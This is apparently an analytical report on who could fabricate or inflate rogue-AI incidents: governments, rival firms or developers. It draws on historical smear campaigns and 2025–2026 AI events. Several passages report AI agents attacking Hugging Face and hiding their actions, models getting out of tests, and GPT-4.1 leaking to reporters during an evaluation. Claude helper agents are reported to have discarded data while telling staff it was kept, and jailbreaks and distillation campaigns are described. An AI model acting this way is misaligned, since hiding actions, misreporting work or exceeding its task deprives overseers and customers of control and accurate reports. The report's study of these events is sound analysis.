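If Anthropic's account is right, officials inflated a small weakness into a national security threat. But Anthropic had lost its best products and had a motive to call the flaw trivial. The AZB's *Anthropic Export Controls*, citing a source familiar with the matter, reports that Anthropic added a safeguard against bypassing Fable's protections and had dealt with the vulnerabilities before Commerce lifted the controls. This suggests that something needed fixing. The most one can say with confidence is that the government did not show its evidence when it acted, and that the company's version is the only detailed one.

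The June order took effect at once, although Anthropic publicly disputed the reasons for it. Officials only had to persuade the company that disobeying would be worse than complying. A government with this kind of legal power may not need people to believe a false claim, at least for a few weeks.

Governments have used secret evidence to support much larger claims. To justify invading Iraq in 2003, American officials cited intelligence about weapons of mass destruction that the public could not examine. Searchers found no stockpiles after the invasion.

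Secrecy also makes it easier for other people to exaggerate. Straight Arrow cites an Associated Press report from June that Mythos had found vulnerabilities in classified American government systems. Some people took this to mean that an AI had hacked the National Security Agency. The analyst Shoshanna Cox replied that such systems have no connection to outside networks, so Mythos would have needed physical access. She had not seen the classified logs, but some false claims about secret systems can be refuted with general knowledge of how their networks are built.

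### Investigators and a willing developer

A government controls classified evidence, and it also commands many of the people who would normally investigate an incident. The FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) both report to officials whom the president appoints. Those officials can choose which agency investigates and how much it publishes. Investigators can still reach an unwelcome conclusion, but their superiors may be able to keep it secret.

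A government normally lacks the developer's side of the record, so to make people believe a false rogue-AI claim about a named model, it would need the developer to agree or stay quiet. The US government has gained some influence over Anthropic and OpenAI. According to The AZB, Anthropic agreed to work with the government on security for Mythos, Fable and future releases, and to report malicious activity involving its models, in return for the lifting of controls. The Commerce Department kept the right to reimpose the controls if Anthropic broke its commitments or circumstances changed. The White House also asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to a small group of government-approved partners.

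A company in that position has a reason to avoid contradicting the government, but so far Anthropic and OpenAI have both objected publicly. Anthropic published its objections the day it received the June order, and it was already suing over the supply-chain label. OpenAI said this kind of government access process should not become the long-term default. In both cases, however, the government was restricting the company. A developer would have less reason to object to a false claim that blamed somebody else.

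A government can also make a company keep quiet much more easily than it can make it lie. Classification rules can forbid a developer to discuss an incident. No provision of the Defense Production Act clearly lets an official order a chief executive to announce an attack that never happened, and customers and shareholders could sue an executive who did so. Silence would leave a false claim unchallenged by the company, but it would not provide the logs that outside experts would ask for.

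A developer that wanted to cooperate would be a bigger problem. It might hope for government contracts, restrictions on its competitors or the leading place in a single national project. If the supposed victim were a government agency, the government would hold the victim logs and the developer would hold the provider logs, so comparing the two would prove very little. A cloud host's records might show too little activity to match the claimed incident. Otherwise, exposing it would depend on people, including engineers who knew the model had been doing something else that week and any evaluators stationed inside the company. This is the hardest false incident in the comparison to expose, and there is no evidence that anyone has tried it.

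A foreign government would be in a much weaker position. It can't compel an American developer to do anything, and it has none of the developer's records. If it accused an American model of attacking its power grid, it could show its own logs, but the developer could check them against the model's records and publish the result. The accusation might convince people at home, particularly if the state controls the press. Abroad, the developer's denial would probably carry more weight unless independent experts could examine the evidence. If the foreign government invented an incident inside the United States, the supposed victim could easily deny it.

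### Who could contradict a government?

American courts are better at deciding whether a president has a power than whether his facts are true. In April 1952, during the Korean War, steelworkers were about to strike. President Harry Truman ordered his commerce secretary to seize most of the country's steel mills, arguing that a stoppage would endanger the troops. Within two months the Supreme Court ruled 6–3 in *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer* that neither the Constitution nor any law gave him that authority.

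The result in *Youngstown* did not depend on whether steel was really about to run out. A president who seized a developer after an AI incident without authorization from Congress could likewise lose in court, even if the incident was genuine. *Youngstown* would protect developers less if Congress had already passed a law allowing the seizure after an incident. A court would then have to look at the facts, and the September ruling on Anthropic suggests that judges may defer heavily to officials on national security.

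Congress can call witnesses, demand documents and refuse to renew a law. In February two Democratic senators, Elizabeth Warren and Andy Kim, objected to Hegseth's threat. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Threat From Hegseth Faces Democratic Criticism* (2026) quotes their warning that using the Defense Production Act against American companies would "shatter the bipartisan consensus" behind the act. Congress is weaker once a president has declared an emergency. It can vote to end the emergency, but he can veto the resolution, and overriding him takes two thirds of both chambers.

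Allied agencies sometimes have their own evidence. Anthropic worked with the UK's AISI and the American government to test Fable's safeguards before its launch, so the British had some basis for judging whether the June jailbreak was serious. An ally could tell Washington privately that a claim looked wrong, but saying so in public would be harder because the two governments share intelligence and neither wants to lose it.

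The remaining check is the risk of a leak. A staged incident would require technicians, lawyers and officials to keep quiet for years, and their reasons for staying loyal could change with the next election. Leaks often come too late to prevent the first use of an emergency power, but that risk should deter anyone who expects to leave office and face prosecutors.

### What governments did with the real incidents

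In the summer of 2026, the American government had real incidents it could use. Members of Congress acted first. On 23 July, two days after OpenAI admitted responsibility for the Hugging Face attack, Ted Lieu and the Texas Republican Nathaniel Moran introduced the AI Kill Switch Act. According to Lieu's announcement, *REPS LIEU AND MORAN INTRODUCE BILL TO REQUIRE KILL SWITCH* (2026), the bill would require developers of the most powerful systems to keep the technical ability to throttle, suspend or shut down those systems.

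Anadolu Agency's *What is the US AI Kill Switch Act* explains that the bill as introduced would also let the homeland security secretary, acting through CISA, order a company to restrict or shut down a system after determining that a "covered incident" had occurred. The secretary would have to consult the commerce secretary and the director of national intelligence. The order would have to be proportionate, and the company would carry it out itself. Defying an emergency order could cost a company up to $20 million a day, according to Reason's *'AI Kill Switch Act' Won't Stop Rogue AI* (2026).

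Under this bill, unintended AI conduct that caused at least 10 deaths or $100 million in economic damage would count as a covered incident. So would several events that need not hurt anyone, such as a system sabotaging an instruction to shut down, hiding its actions from monitoring, or pursuing a goal its developer never intended. These events would mostly happen inside a company's systems. Unlike the laws in the table above, the bill would give officials powers simply because an AI had gone rogue. That would make it more useful to stage or inflate a small incident, even though the bill's purpose is to let officials act early.

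The bill offers some protection against this. A company that received an order would have to preserve the model's weights and operational records, and officials could verify compliance through audits, on-site inspections and forensic reviews. A secretary who had made a false claim would be ordering the company to keep evidence that the claim was false. An honest court or a later administration could use those records, but they would not bring back any customers the company had lost during a shutdown.

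A secretary could have called the Hugging Face attack a covered incident without exaggerating it, since some agents had tried to hide what they had done. But the bill might not have applied to the model mainly involved. OpenAI attributed most of the intrusion to an internal model, and according to Anadolu Agency, the bill applies to companies that offer a system to outside users and earn at least $500 million a year from it.

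Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, told Reason that the power was "far more likely to be used in the wrong ways" than to stop an emergency. His main example was companies doing the legal minimum on safety, and he did not suggest that officials would invent incidents.

President Trump instead dismissed warnings about AI. On 14 September, two days after Amodei published his call to slow down, Trump phoned Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, who was on stage at a technology summit in Los Angeles and put him on speakerphone. "The whole thing is a hoax," Trump said, according to IBTimes Australia's *Trump Crashes Jensen Huang's Stage Talk*. He called data centres "the oil of the next 20, 25 years" and claimed that people who warned about AI were playing into China's hands, but offered no evidence of a Chinese role. In the remarks quoted from that day, he denied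 that AI would take over the world but did not deny that agents had broken into companies.

The same administration had forced two of Anthropic's models offline three months before. Trump's post on his own platform earlier that day helps explain the combination. Raj (2026), in *I'm telling you, it's a hoax*, quotes him writing that the only guardrail AI needs is "a STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT" and boasting that his administration had stopped AI "people" like Amodei from doing bad things. He was rejecting general rules while claiming the right to intervene himself. A president with that view has little to gain from a rogue-AI scare, which would mainly strengthen the case for rules that bind him and the industry he wants to grow.

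Later events fit this reading. The White House accord that he signed two weeks later was voluntary. In November, according to IBTimes UK, his AI task force discussed how to get banks, energy firms and emergency services to report AI-powered attacks, and how to let critical infrastructure providers do so without fear of legal consequences. The administration took its two harshest measures against a developer in February and June, before OpenAI's agents attacked anyone, and asked for cooperation after the attack.

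This evidence covers only one administration during one year, and a president who wanted a single national AI project might have treated the same events very differently. It still counts against the idea that governments in general are waiting for a rogue AI to use as an excuse. The American government got much of what it wanted from export controls and procurement law, and incidents that embarrassed an industry it was promoting were mostly a nuisance to it.

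Members of Congress who want binding rules had more to gain from the incidents than the president did. Their position will improve in January 2027, when Democrats take control of both chambers, and the public may be receptive. A University of Massachusetts poll cited by IBTimes UK found that 57% of Americans thought Trump had handled AI poorly and 23% thought he had handled it well. But legislators don't command the FBI or run any AI systems that could plausibly go wrong. They could inflate an incident in a hearing, where the developer could answer them in public, but they would need somebody else to stage one.

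## What could a rival company gain, and what would stop it?

A rival company would need customers, journalists or officials to act on its accusation, because it can't order a developer to do anything. If they believed it, the accused developer might lose customers, have to postpone a release, face an investigation or become subject to rules that don't apply to the accuser.

A single finding can take a company's best models offline. This happened to Anthropic in June, when an export order took down its two best models after Amazon found a jailbreak. Amazon makes its own models, but it is also a large investor in Anthropic and sells Claude to its cloud customers, so the order probably cost it money. A competitor without those ties would have gained from the order.

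The main deterrent for a rival is that fear and new rules seldom affect only the company that caused them. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, but six companies signed the White House accord that followed, and the AI Kill Switch Act would cover any developer above its revenue threshold. A rival that accuses another company also invites questions about its own record. Anthropic could not easily call OpenAI uniquely careless, because Claude models had also got out of their tests.

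### When an accusation pays

An invented market illustrates the trade-off. The leader sells $60 billion a year, the second company $40 billion, and a challenger $10 billion. The challenger's models are open-weight, so anyone can download and run them. One company falsely accuses another of a serious AI incident, and people believe it. The accused loses a tenth of its sales, and at least half of that goes to the larger of the other two. If the fear spreads, each of them also loses a tenth of its own sales because of nervous customers and new rules.

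| Accuser | Accused | Sales won | Cost if fear spreads | Net if fear spreads | Net if blame stays on the accused |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leader | Second | 3 | 6 | −3 | +3 |
| Second | Leader | 5 | 4 | +1 | +5 |
| Challenger | Leader | 1 | 1 | 0 | +1 |
| Leader | Challenger | 0.5 | 6 | −5.5 | +0.5 |

(Figures in billions of dollars a year.)

When fear spreads, only the second company profits, because it picks up most of the leader's lost customers and has less to lose. That profit would disappear if the scare cost everyone 12.5% instead of 10%. The challenger breaks even at 10%, but new rules might cost it far more, since a developer can't easily shut down a model that strangers run on their own machines. When the blame stays on the accused, every accusation in the table is profitable.

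The accuser must also consider getting caught. If G is its net gain when people believe the lie, L its loss when somebody exposes it, and q the chance of exposure, lying pays on average only if

q < G / (G + L).

Suppose exposure would cost the second company $20 billion in customers, damages and fines. If fear spreads, the company gains $1 billion, and the lie pays only when the chance of exposure is below 1/21, or about 5%. If the blame stays on the leader, the gain is $5 billion and the limit rises to 20%. A foreign challenger whose customers and courts didn't much care might lose only $2 billion, so it could accept a one-in-three risk for a $1 billion gain.

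L is almost zero when an accusation is true, so a rival does best to find a real fault, preferably one whose consequences will fall on someone else, and describe it in the worst light. The two best-documented campaigns of this kind, 134 years apart, mostly worked that way.

### Harold Brown and the "executioner's current"

In the 1880s Thomas Edison's company sold direct current, while George Westinghouse's sold alternating current, which could travel much further at a reasonable cost. *The Cruel Animal Testing Behind Thomas Edison's Quest* (Kean, 2021) describes how an electrician named Harold Brown forced a 76-pound Newfoundland mix into a wooden cage on a stage at Columbia College in New York in July 1888. The dog survived direct-current shocks of up to 1,000 volts, then died after 300 volts of alternating current.

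The order of the shocks spoils the comparison, because the dog had already received several when the last one killed it. In *Letter from Arthur Edwin Kennelly to Electrical Review*, written from Edison's own laboratory that September, Kennelly called a critic's point about the experiment "undeniable", though he disputed much else in the critic's article. Brown had answered the objection within days by killing three more dogs with alternating current alone.

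New York State was then choosing a method of electrical execution, and a chair that ran on Westinghouse's machines would link Westinghouse's current with death. According to Scientific American's *The Westinghouse/Edison Rivalry*, Edison had calves and a horse electrocuted for the state's committee, and he was secretly paying Harold P. Brown, whom the state had hired to build the chair. Westinghouse refused to sell the state his dynamos, but by May 1889 the state had bought three, and Brown claimed credit for the purchase in *Letter from Harold P Brown to Thomas Alva Edison*.

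In a December 1888 circular, Brown warned of the "executioner's current" and asked readers to tell him about local deaths and injuries from electric lighting. In his October 1889 *Letter from Harold P Brown to Thomas Alva Edison*, he counted 10 deaths in 1886, 19 in 1887 and 42 in 1888, and blamed the increase on alternating current. But his list came from newspapers and correspondence, his totals covered every kind of electric lighting, and electric lighting was spreading quickly. Counts of AI incidents taken from public posts have the same weakness.

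Brown was right that alternating current at the usual frequencies is more dangerous to the heart than direct current at the same voltage. But he stretched this into a case against the whole system, even though transformers lowered the voltage before the current entered a house and high-voltage direct current for street lamps also killed people.

In August 1889 the New York Sun printed letters stolen from Brown's office that showed his dealings with Edison's company. A year later New York executed William Kemmler with alternating current, but customers still bought it. Westinghouse used it to light the Chicago World's Fair in 1893, and by then Edison's old company had merged into General Electric and was selling alternating current too.

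### Facebook's campaign against TikTok

In March 2022 the Washington Post reported that Facebook's parent company, Meta, was paying the Republican consulting firm Targeted Victory to turn Americans against TikTok. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Facebook paid a GOP consulting firm to malign TikTok* (2022) reprints the report, which relies on the firm's internal emails. One director wrote that Meta was "the current punching bag" but TikTok was "the real threat". Another staffer hoped for headlines presenting TikTok as the most harmful social media space for children.

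The firm placed opinion pieces and letters in regional newspapers and looked for local political reporters who could serve as a "back channel". It also kept a shared document called "Bad TikTok Clips". Some of the clips were about "devious licks", a challenge in which students vandalised school property. A podcast investigation found that rumours of this challenge had first spread on Facebook. The firm also promoted rumours of a "Slap a Teacher" challenge, which had started on Facebook too and described a challenge that did not exist on TikTok. Both are misattributed incidents, because Meta's contractor blamed a rival for rumours that had spread on Meta's own site. The emails don't show that anyone at the firm invented the rumours or knew where they came from.

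The campaign mixed these stories with reasonable questions about TikTok's Chinese owner and its handling of data. Meta defended the campaign, saying that all platforms should face scrutiny in line with their growth. The company had used such methods before. An Associated Press story in Fortune (2022) reports that Facebook hired a public relations firm to plant stories against Google in 2011 and another to research its critics in 2018. Facebook's head of communications took the blame for the 2018 campaign and left.

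In 2024 Congress ordered TikTok's owner to sell the app's American business or face a ban. Legislators' main concern was Chinese control, which was also the most truthful part of the campaign. Nobody has shown that the campaign led to the law.

Both campaigns came to light when somebody passed on private correspondence. Analysing the dog or the TikTok videos would have shown that the claims were weak, but not who was paying for them.

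### What a rival can do with a public model

Anyone with an account can test a competitor's model. A rival could put it through thousands of strange situations and publish only the worst result, without describing the set-up. In this report's terms, that would be a provoked incident. OpenAI and Anthropic put each other's models through strange situations in the summer of 2025, and the details they published show how much the set-up can matter.

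*Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise* (Bowman, Srivastava and colleagues, 2025) describes Anthropic's half of the exercise. In one simulated case, an AI auditor gave OpenAI's GPT-4.1 full control of a city's water supply during a drought. The model found that luxury hotels were getting over 200 times more water per person than the slums. The auditor then added a notice to the result of one of the model's commands, pointing to a file of journalists' contacts. GPT-4.1 emailed the reporters without being told to leak anything, though the researchers call the notice "somewhat gratuitous".

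A competitor that published only the email could have announced that OpenAI's model had leaked documents to the press. OpenAI could have responded by finding the account in its logs and publishing the instructions, along with the many conversations in which nothing alarming happened. This defence works only if the provider identifies the right account before its records expire, and it lets the provider choose which prompts the public sees.

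A provider can also cut off a rival's access to its models. According to Briefly's *Anthropic and OpenAI publish joint alignment tests*, Anthropic revoked OpenAI's access shortly after the tests, in a dispute over terms of use. Providers have legitimate reasons to stop competitors from studying their models too closely, but they can use the same power to keep out a critic.

The developer of an open-weight model has no account records to publish, but anyone can download the official files and repeat a published test. This makes claims about how the model behaves in a test easier to check, and the developer can't block the people checking them. If an accuser tested an altered copy and hands it over, comparing it with the official files would show the difference. A claim that the model did damage on a company's private server is much harder for the developer to answer, because only that company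 has the logs.

A rival's claims about a model are easier to check when its weights are open, as with GLM-5.3 from the Chinese company Zhipu. CNN Chile's *Anthropic acusa a empresas chinas de copiar su inteligencia artificial* reports that Anthropic found the model's safeguards easy to get round. The US government's testing centre separately rated it the most capable open-weight model so far at hacking. Both American organisations may be biased against a Chinese model, but sceptics in other countries could download it and test these claims.

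### Testing each other in the open

The 2025 exercise also shows that rivals can test each other's models instead of accusing each other. Each company ran its own safety tests on the other's public models, with some outside filters relaxed, and they published the results together on 27 August. Bowman and colleagues rated OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini at least as well aligned as Anthropic's own models, but found GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 more willing than they expected to help with clearly harmful requests, including planning attacks.

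OpenAI (2025) reported that the Claude models were better than its own at putting a developer's instructions ahead of a user's, but worse than o3 and o4-mini at resisting jailbreaks. On its tests of whether models make up facts, the Claude models refused to answer up to 70% of the time. OpenAI and Anthropic both published findings that favoured the other company's models, which a company running a smear would be unlikely to do.

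The comparisons aren't quite fair, as both companies warn in their reports. Some of OpenAI's test prompts came from people who had been attacking particular models, so the prompts might have missed weaknesses in other models. Anthropic used a Claude model to score the conversations, though the scorer did not usually see which model it was judging. Neither company tested unreleased models, where a rival could discover the most. They also exchanged results before publication, which reduced misunderstandings but gave each a reason to be polite about the other. The exercise is good evidence that rivals can find faults in each other's models and describe the set-up honestly. It would do little to settle a hostile accusation, because both companies had to agree to take part.

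### Charges of copying

Most accusations between AI companies in 2026 concerned distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. Developers often do this with their own models. In February, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accused the Chinese firms DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts for over 16 million exchanges with Claude. OpenAI had made similar complaints about DeepSeek to a House committee earlier that month, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic says Chinese AI firms, including DeepSeek, 'distilled' Claude* (2026).

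An accusation of copying is aimed at a company's staff, not at a rogue AI, but it raises the same problem of evidence. The alleged victim is the provider, so one company holds both the provider logs and the victim logs. Anthropic said it identified the culprits through internet addresses, shared payment methods, request data that matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff, and confirmation from partners it did not name. Its post said it was making the evidence available, but it published totals and a single sample prompt that only approximated the real ones. Tom's Hardware noted in *Anthropic accuses DeepSeek, other Chinese AI developers of 'industrial-scale' copying* that this was still more than OpenAI had offered.

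Later figures were larger and harder to compare. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic accuses Alibaba of running largest distillation campaign against Claude*, reports that Anthropic, in a letter to US senators, blamed Alibaba's Qwen lab for nearly 29 million exchanges through 25,000 accounts between April and June. In September Anthropic attributed to Alibaba more than 151 million exchanges between May and July, peaking at nearly 3 million a day from more than 3,500 accounts, according to Internazionale's *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models* (2026). The periods overlap, yet the second total is five times the first, with far fewer accounts. Outsiders can't tell whether the campaign grew, Anthropic got better at detecting it, or Anthropic counted the accounts differently.

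When President Trump's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, accused Moonshot in July of stealing American technology, Moonshot employee Randy Xian joked that his company must have trained its Kimi K3 model in 15 days, since Fable 5 went public on 1 July and K3 came out on the 15th. *AI experts blast US claims of 'IP theft' by Moonshot's Kimi K3* (Shen, 2026) quotes him alongside other experts who complained that officials had shown no evidence. The timing only partly answers the accusation, because Fable had already been available in June before the export order, and Moonshot could have learned from older Claude models. According to the September report, Moonshot had sent its customers' requests to Claude, mostly to the Opus models, and trained on the replies. *Anthropic Accuses Chinese Models Moonshot & DeepSeek Of Secretly Routing Claude Data* (Free Press Journal, 2026) puts the total at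 more than 23 million exchanges in three months.

The same report shows why a provider might not publish everything. The relayed requests contained private and even military material from people who did not know Anthropic was receiving it. Anthropic described a few of the most striking requests and withheld the rest.

On 30 September, OpenAI also linked part of a campaign across more than 15,000 users to people connected with Moonshot. International Business Times UK's *DeepSeek and Moonshot AI Accused of Copying GPT-6 Astra Capabilities* reports that Moonshot has denied building its models by distillation, and that no independent party has published server logs, account records or training data that would settle the matter.

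The charges are probably true in outline, because they are specific and two companies with separate logs made them, but the totals rest on the accusers' word. Both companies compete with the accused, and Anthropic argued in its February post that distillation strengthens the case for export controls on chips. Those controls fall on Chinese companies and do Anthropic little harm, as in the last column of the invented table. *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance* (Chen and Zhang, 2026), published in China's state-run Global Times, quotes an expert who calls this kicking away the ladder. He used to run a research institute at SenseTime, which Anthropic added to its list of accused copiers in September.

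### Accusations about safety

Companies have been more careful when the subject is dangerous AI. On 18 November 2026, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading, an interviewer asked Sam Altman whether Anthropic's approach was safe. He replied, "I don't know," and added that Anthropic didn't really know what OpenAI was doing either, according to TheWrap's *Sam Altman Says He Doesn't Know if Anthropic's AI Development Is Safe*. A scare that week could have hurt Anthropic, which was raising $81.3 billion. But California had sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack two days before the interview, and Altman was calling for more caution across the industry.

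The harsher attack came from a non-profit, the Center for AI Safety, which said in a statement that day that Anthropic "is not a safe AI company". Mint's *Anthropic is not a safe AI company?* lists co-founders of Hugging Face and xAI among the signatories. The quoted criticisms concern Anthropic's policies and lobbying, which anyone can look up, rather than a hidden incident.

If fear of AI brings expensive rules, smaller competitors gain by persuading people that the fear is false. In *Europe's $2B AI upstart says OpenAI, Anthropic are lying about safety*, VandeHei (2026) quotes the upstart's chief executive, Uljan Sharka, accusing the two companies of "a big lie".

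A rival can also benefit without doing anything. Late in November, Jake Kozloski, who runs the matchmaking company Keeper, asked Google's Gemini 4 Neon to check whether Claude had sabotaged Keeper's code. Freedom Bunker's *Anthropic Insists Claude Isn’t Secretly Sabotaging Code As Dating App Posts Receipts* (2026) reports that Neon replied that it had, in one case "intentionally". Kozloski then published a timeline from his company's logs. By his account, Claude's helper agents labelled skin tone a protected trait and dropped members' preferences about it, while Claude told staff that those preferences would be kept.

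That is a real failure, and the false reports are the worst part, but it is weak evidence of sabotage. The same rule also threw out preferences about freckles, which the software didn't track, so the rule looks more like a clumsy filter. The word "intentionally" came from a competitor's model that had been asked a leading question. Anthropic denies sabotage, and nothing suggests that Google asked for the audit. Keeper could make its case only because, as the customer, it had its own records and didn't need Anthropic's.

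### False advertising, defamation and competition law

American law gives an accused company three main ways to respond. Under the Lanham Act, it can sue a competitor whose advertising makes false or misleading factual claims about its products, if those claims are likely to cost it sales. The company would have a strong case if a rival's advertisement cited an invented log as proof that the company's model had committed sabotage. A research paper, a news interview or testimony to Congress usually wouldn't count as advertising.

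Defamation law covers those settings better, though witnesses before Congress generally have immunity. The accused company must show a false statement of fact that damaged its reputation, and "unsafe" is often just an opinion. A famous developer would probably also count as a public figure, so it would have to prove that the accuser knew the claim was false or recklessly ignored the truth. An accuser who exaggerated a real fault would often avoid liability under this test, but one who invented an incident would not. Spreading a false story to move a listed company's share price could also break securities law.

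Competition law offers the least protection in the United States, where courts seldom treat lies about a rival as an antitrust offence on their own. In *Noerr* (1961), the Supreme Court held that antitrust law did not forbid a publicity campaign to win legislation, even though railroads had secretly run it against truckers through apparently independent groups. A developer that takes a grim story about its rival to Congress would have similar protection. Europe is stricter with dominant companies. In 2024 the European Commission fined the drug maker Teva €462.6 million, partly for spreading misleading doubts about a competitor's medicine.

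A lawsuit might be most useful for forcing the accuser to hand over emails, since private correspondence exposed both Brown and Targeted Victory. But the accuser could also demand the developer's records. A developer whose own transcripts contain embarrassing incidents might prefer to deny the false incident publicly and not sue.

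## What could a developer's leaders gain from dramatising their own incident?

A developer's leaders can accuse their own model without risking a defamation suit, and they already have the logs, which a rival would lack. Critics have suspected for years that leaders take advantage of this. In its strongest form, the charge is that a frightening model looks powerful to investors, and that frightened governments write rules that established companies can afford to follow but newcomers can't.

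A real break-in to another company's servers would serve this purpose better than any warning, because it would show what a model can do, whereas anyone can claim that a model might one day be dangerous. The leaders could describe the event in the most alarming terms their logs allow, without having to stage anything.

### From GPT-2 to the tobacco comparison

John Thickstun, the Cornell computer scientist who called the Hugging Face affair a public-relations story, traces the strategy to February 2019. That month, OpenAI released only a small version of GPT-2, a model that could fluently continue a passage of text for several paragraphs. According to Hindustan Times, OpenAI feared that people would use the full model for mass disinformation. It released larger versions over the following months and the full model that November, saying it had seen no strong evidence of misuse.

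Between those dates OpenAI set up a company that could take investors' money, and Microsoft put in $1 billion. The timing fits the accusation, especially as OpenAI then had no product to show investors. But it doesn't show that the warning brought in the money, because Microsoft could judge OpenAI's research directly. GPT-2 also hadn't caused any incident for OpenAI to dramatise.

Kayser-Bril (2026), in *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy*, makes a fuller version of the charge for AlgorithmWatch, a Berlin group that studies automated decisions. He compares AI developers with the cigarette makers who met at New York's Plaza Hotel in December 1953 and chose to answer evidence of harm by asking for more research. He argues that AI executives talk up a catastrophe that hasn't happened, which leads politicians to pay less attention to harms that have already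 occurred, such as discrimination and deepfakes, and to believe that only the developers can control AI.

Much of his evidence is European. The European Commission's 2021 documents on AI risk did not mention societal collapse. In September 2023 the Commission's president, Ursula von der Leyen, repeated a warning that the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic had signed that May. She then praised the industry's voluntary rules in the United States. A few months later, he writes, she pushed to weaken much of the AI Act.

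That is weak evidence for a claim about cause. The final EU AI Act put duties on developers of the most capable general-purpose models, which the Commission's 2021 draft did not, so fear of future systems may have brought developers more regulation in Europe. Kayser-Bril also points out that Elon Musk signed the March 2023 call for a moratorium on new language models and then ignored it. That is a fair reason to doubt Musk, but the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic did not sign the letter. Kayser-Bril thinks it less likely that executives made a secret agreement than that they noticed the story worked.

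All these warnings concerned things that might happen. It is hard to sue over a forecast, and nobody can check one against server logs, so a company takes much less risk by warning of future danger than by reporting an incident of its own.

### Bootleggers and Baptists

The part of the charge that concerns regulation is usually called "bootleggers and Baptists", after a 1983 article by Bruce Yandle, an economist who had worked at the US Federal Trade Commission. Parts of the American South banned the sale of alcohol on Sundays. Baptists supported the ban on moral grounds, and bootleggers supported it because it closed their legal competitors for one day a week. Politicians could use the Baptists' respectable argument to help the bootleggers without mentioning them. Yandle thought that rules with both kinds of backer tend to last.

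The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen applied the idea of "Baptists and bootleggers" to AI in *Why AI Will Save the World* (2023). His Baptists sincerely fear AI, and his bootleggers are executives who would profit if regulation shielded a few large developers from start-ups and open-source competitors. Andreessen invests in AI start-ups, so he had a financial interest in the argument too.

Yandle's theory can hold even when everyone is sincere, and one person can belong to both groups. A chief executive can be afraid of AI and also own shares in a company that regulation would protect, so sincerity doesn't rule out self-interest. Albergotti (2025), in *White House feud with Anthropic reveals broader AI safety concerns*, judged that Dario Amodei and his co-founder Jack Clark "aren't faking it". He also reports that Liron Shapira, an AI safety commentator, agrees that Anthropic's staff are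 worried but thinks the company still benefits, because its existence makes it seem acceptable for anyone to build AI.

The wording of the rules a company asks for is better evidence of its motives. Suppose a law costs every developer $20 million a year in staff and audits. That is 0.03% of revenue for a company with sales of $60 billion, and 20% for a start-up with sales of $100 million. A company that wanted to burden smaller rivals would want the law to cover both. If the law exempts companies with sales below $500 million, the start-up pays nothing, and the largest share any company pays is 4%, just above the threshold.

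### Sacks against Anthropic

California's SB 53 sets a threshold at exactly that figure, and Anthropic supported the bill. On 14 October 2025, two weeks after it became law, the White House's AI adviser David Sacks accused the company of "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". Sacks was answering a post by Clark, and blamed Anthropic for a "state regulatory frenzy" that he said was hurting start-ups (Pietsch, 2025, *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*). Clark called the attack "perplexing" (The Decoder, *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"*).

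Amodei replied a week later in *A statement from Dario Amodei on Anthropic's commitment to American AI leadership* (2025). He wrote that SB 53 exempts companies with revenue below $500 million, that Anthropic had proposed an early version of the exemption, and that hurting start-ups would make no sense for Anthropic because tens of thousands of them are its customers. He overstates the exemption a little. The heavier duties apply only above that threshold, but smaller companies that train frontier models must still report critical incidents.

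This is a good answer about start-ups. As for large competitors, Nolan (2025), in *Reid Hoffman rallies behind Anthropic in clash with Trump administration*, reports that Anthropic was the only major AI lab to back the bill. If SB 53 protected the leading developers, more of them would probably have supported it. A narrower version of the charge still holds, because a company that already publishes its safety plans loses less than its rivals when a law makes everyone do so. Amodei also used the statement to argue against selling American chips to Chinese data centres, and restricting those sales would hold back Anthropic's Chinese competitors.

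Nearly everyone in this quarrel had a stake in it. Reid Hoffman, who defended Anthropic, said his firm had invested in the company, and Musk, who endorsed Sacks, runs a competing developer.

Sacks repeated the accusation in August 2026, a month after the Hugging Face attack. He compared a federal AI regulator to the offices that license American drivers, and predicted long queues of models waiting for approval (Kahn, 2026, *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI’*). Amodei said that Anthropic tries hard to propose rules that slow down frontier companies and favour smaller ones. Sacks has a stronger case against licensing than against SB 53, since a start-up may run out of money while waiting for approval. But he was attacking a possible regulator, and he produced no evidence that Anthropic had exaggerated any particular event.

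### The espionage report of November 2025

The best-known accusation of that kind concerns a hacking campaign that Anthropic made public on 13 November 2025. *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) reported that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used Claude Code, the company's programming agent, against about thirty organisations and had got into a small number of them. The operators pretended to be testing defences for a legitimate security firm and split the attack into small tasks that looked innocent. Anthropic said that Claude did 80–90% of the work and that people stepped in at perhaps four to six decision points per campaign.

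People chose the targets and gave the orders, so this was not a claim that an AI had gone rogue. The doubts were about how much Claude had done alone and how new the attack was.

| Claim | What Anthropic published | What was missing |
|---|---|---|
| Claude did 80–90% of the tactical work | A description of request volumes and speed, and two worked examples with times | Prompts, logs, and the method for measuring "work" |
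| About thirty targets, a handful breached | The types of organisation | Names, or confirmation from any victim |
| A Chinese state group did it | A statement of high confidence | Technical evidence that outsiders could check |

Security researchers complained most about the last gap. Murray (2025), in *An AI lab says Chinese-backed bots are running cyber espionage attacks*, explains that a report on an intrusion usually includes indicators of compromise, such as the attackers' tools and the addresses of the computers they used. Other organisations can search their own records for these signs to learn whether they were victims too. Anthropic published no such indicators. One consultant quoted in The Stack's *Backlash over Anthropic AI cyberattack paper mounts* called the report "90% Flex 10% Value", and the researcher Daniel Card called it "a marketing stunt", according to heise online's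 *Autonomous AI Cyberattack*.

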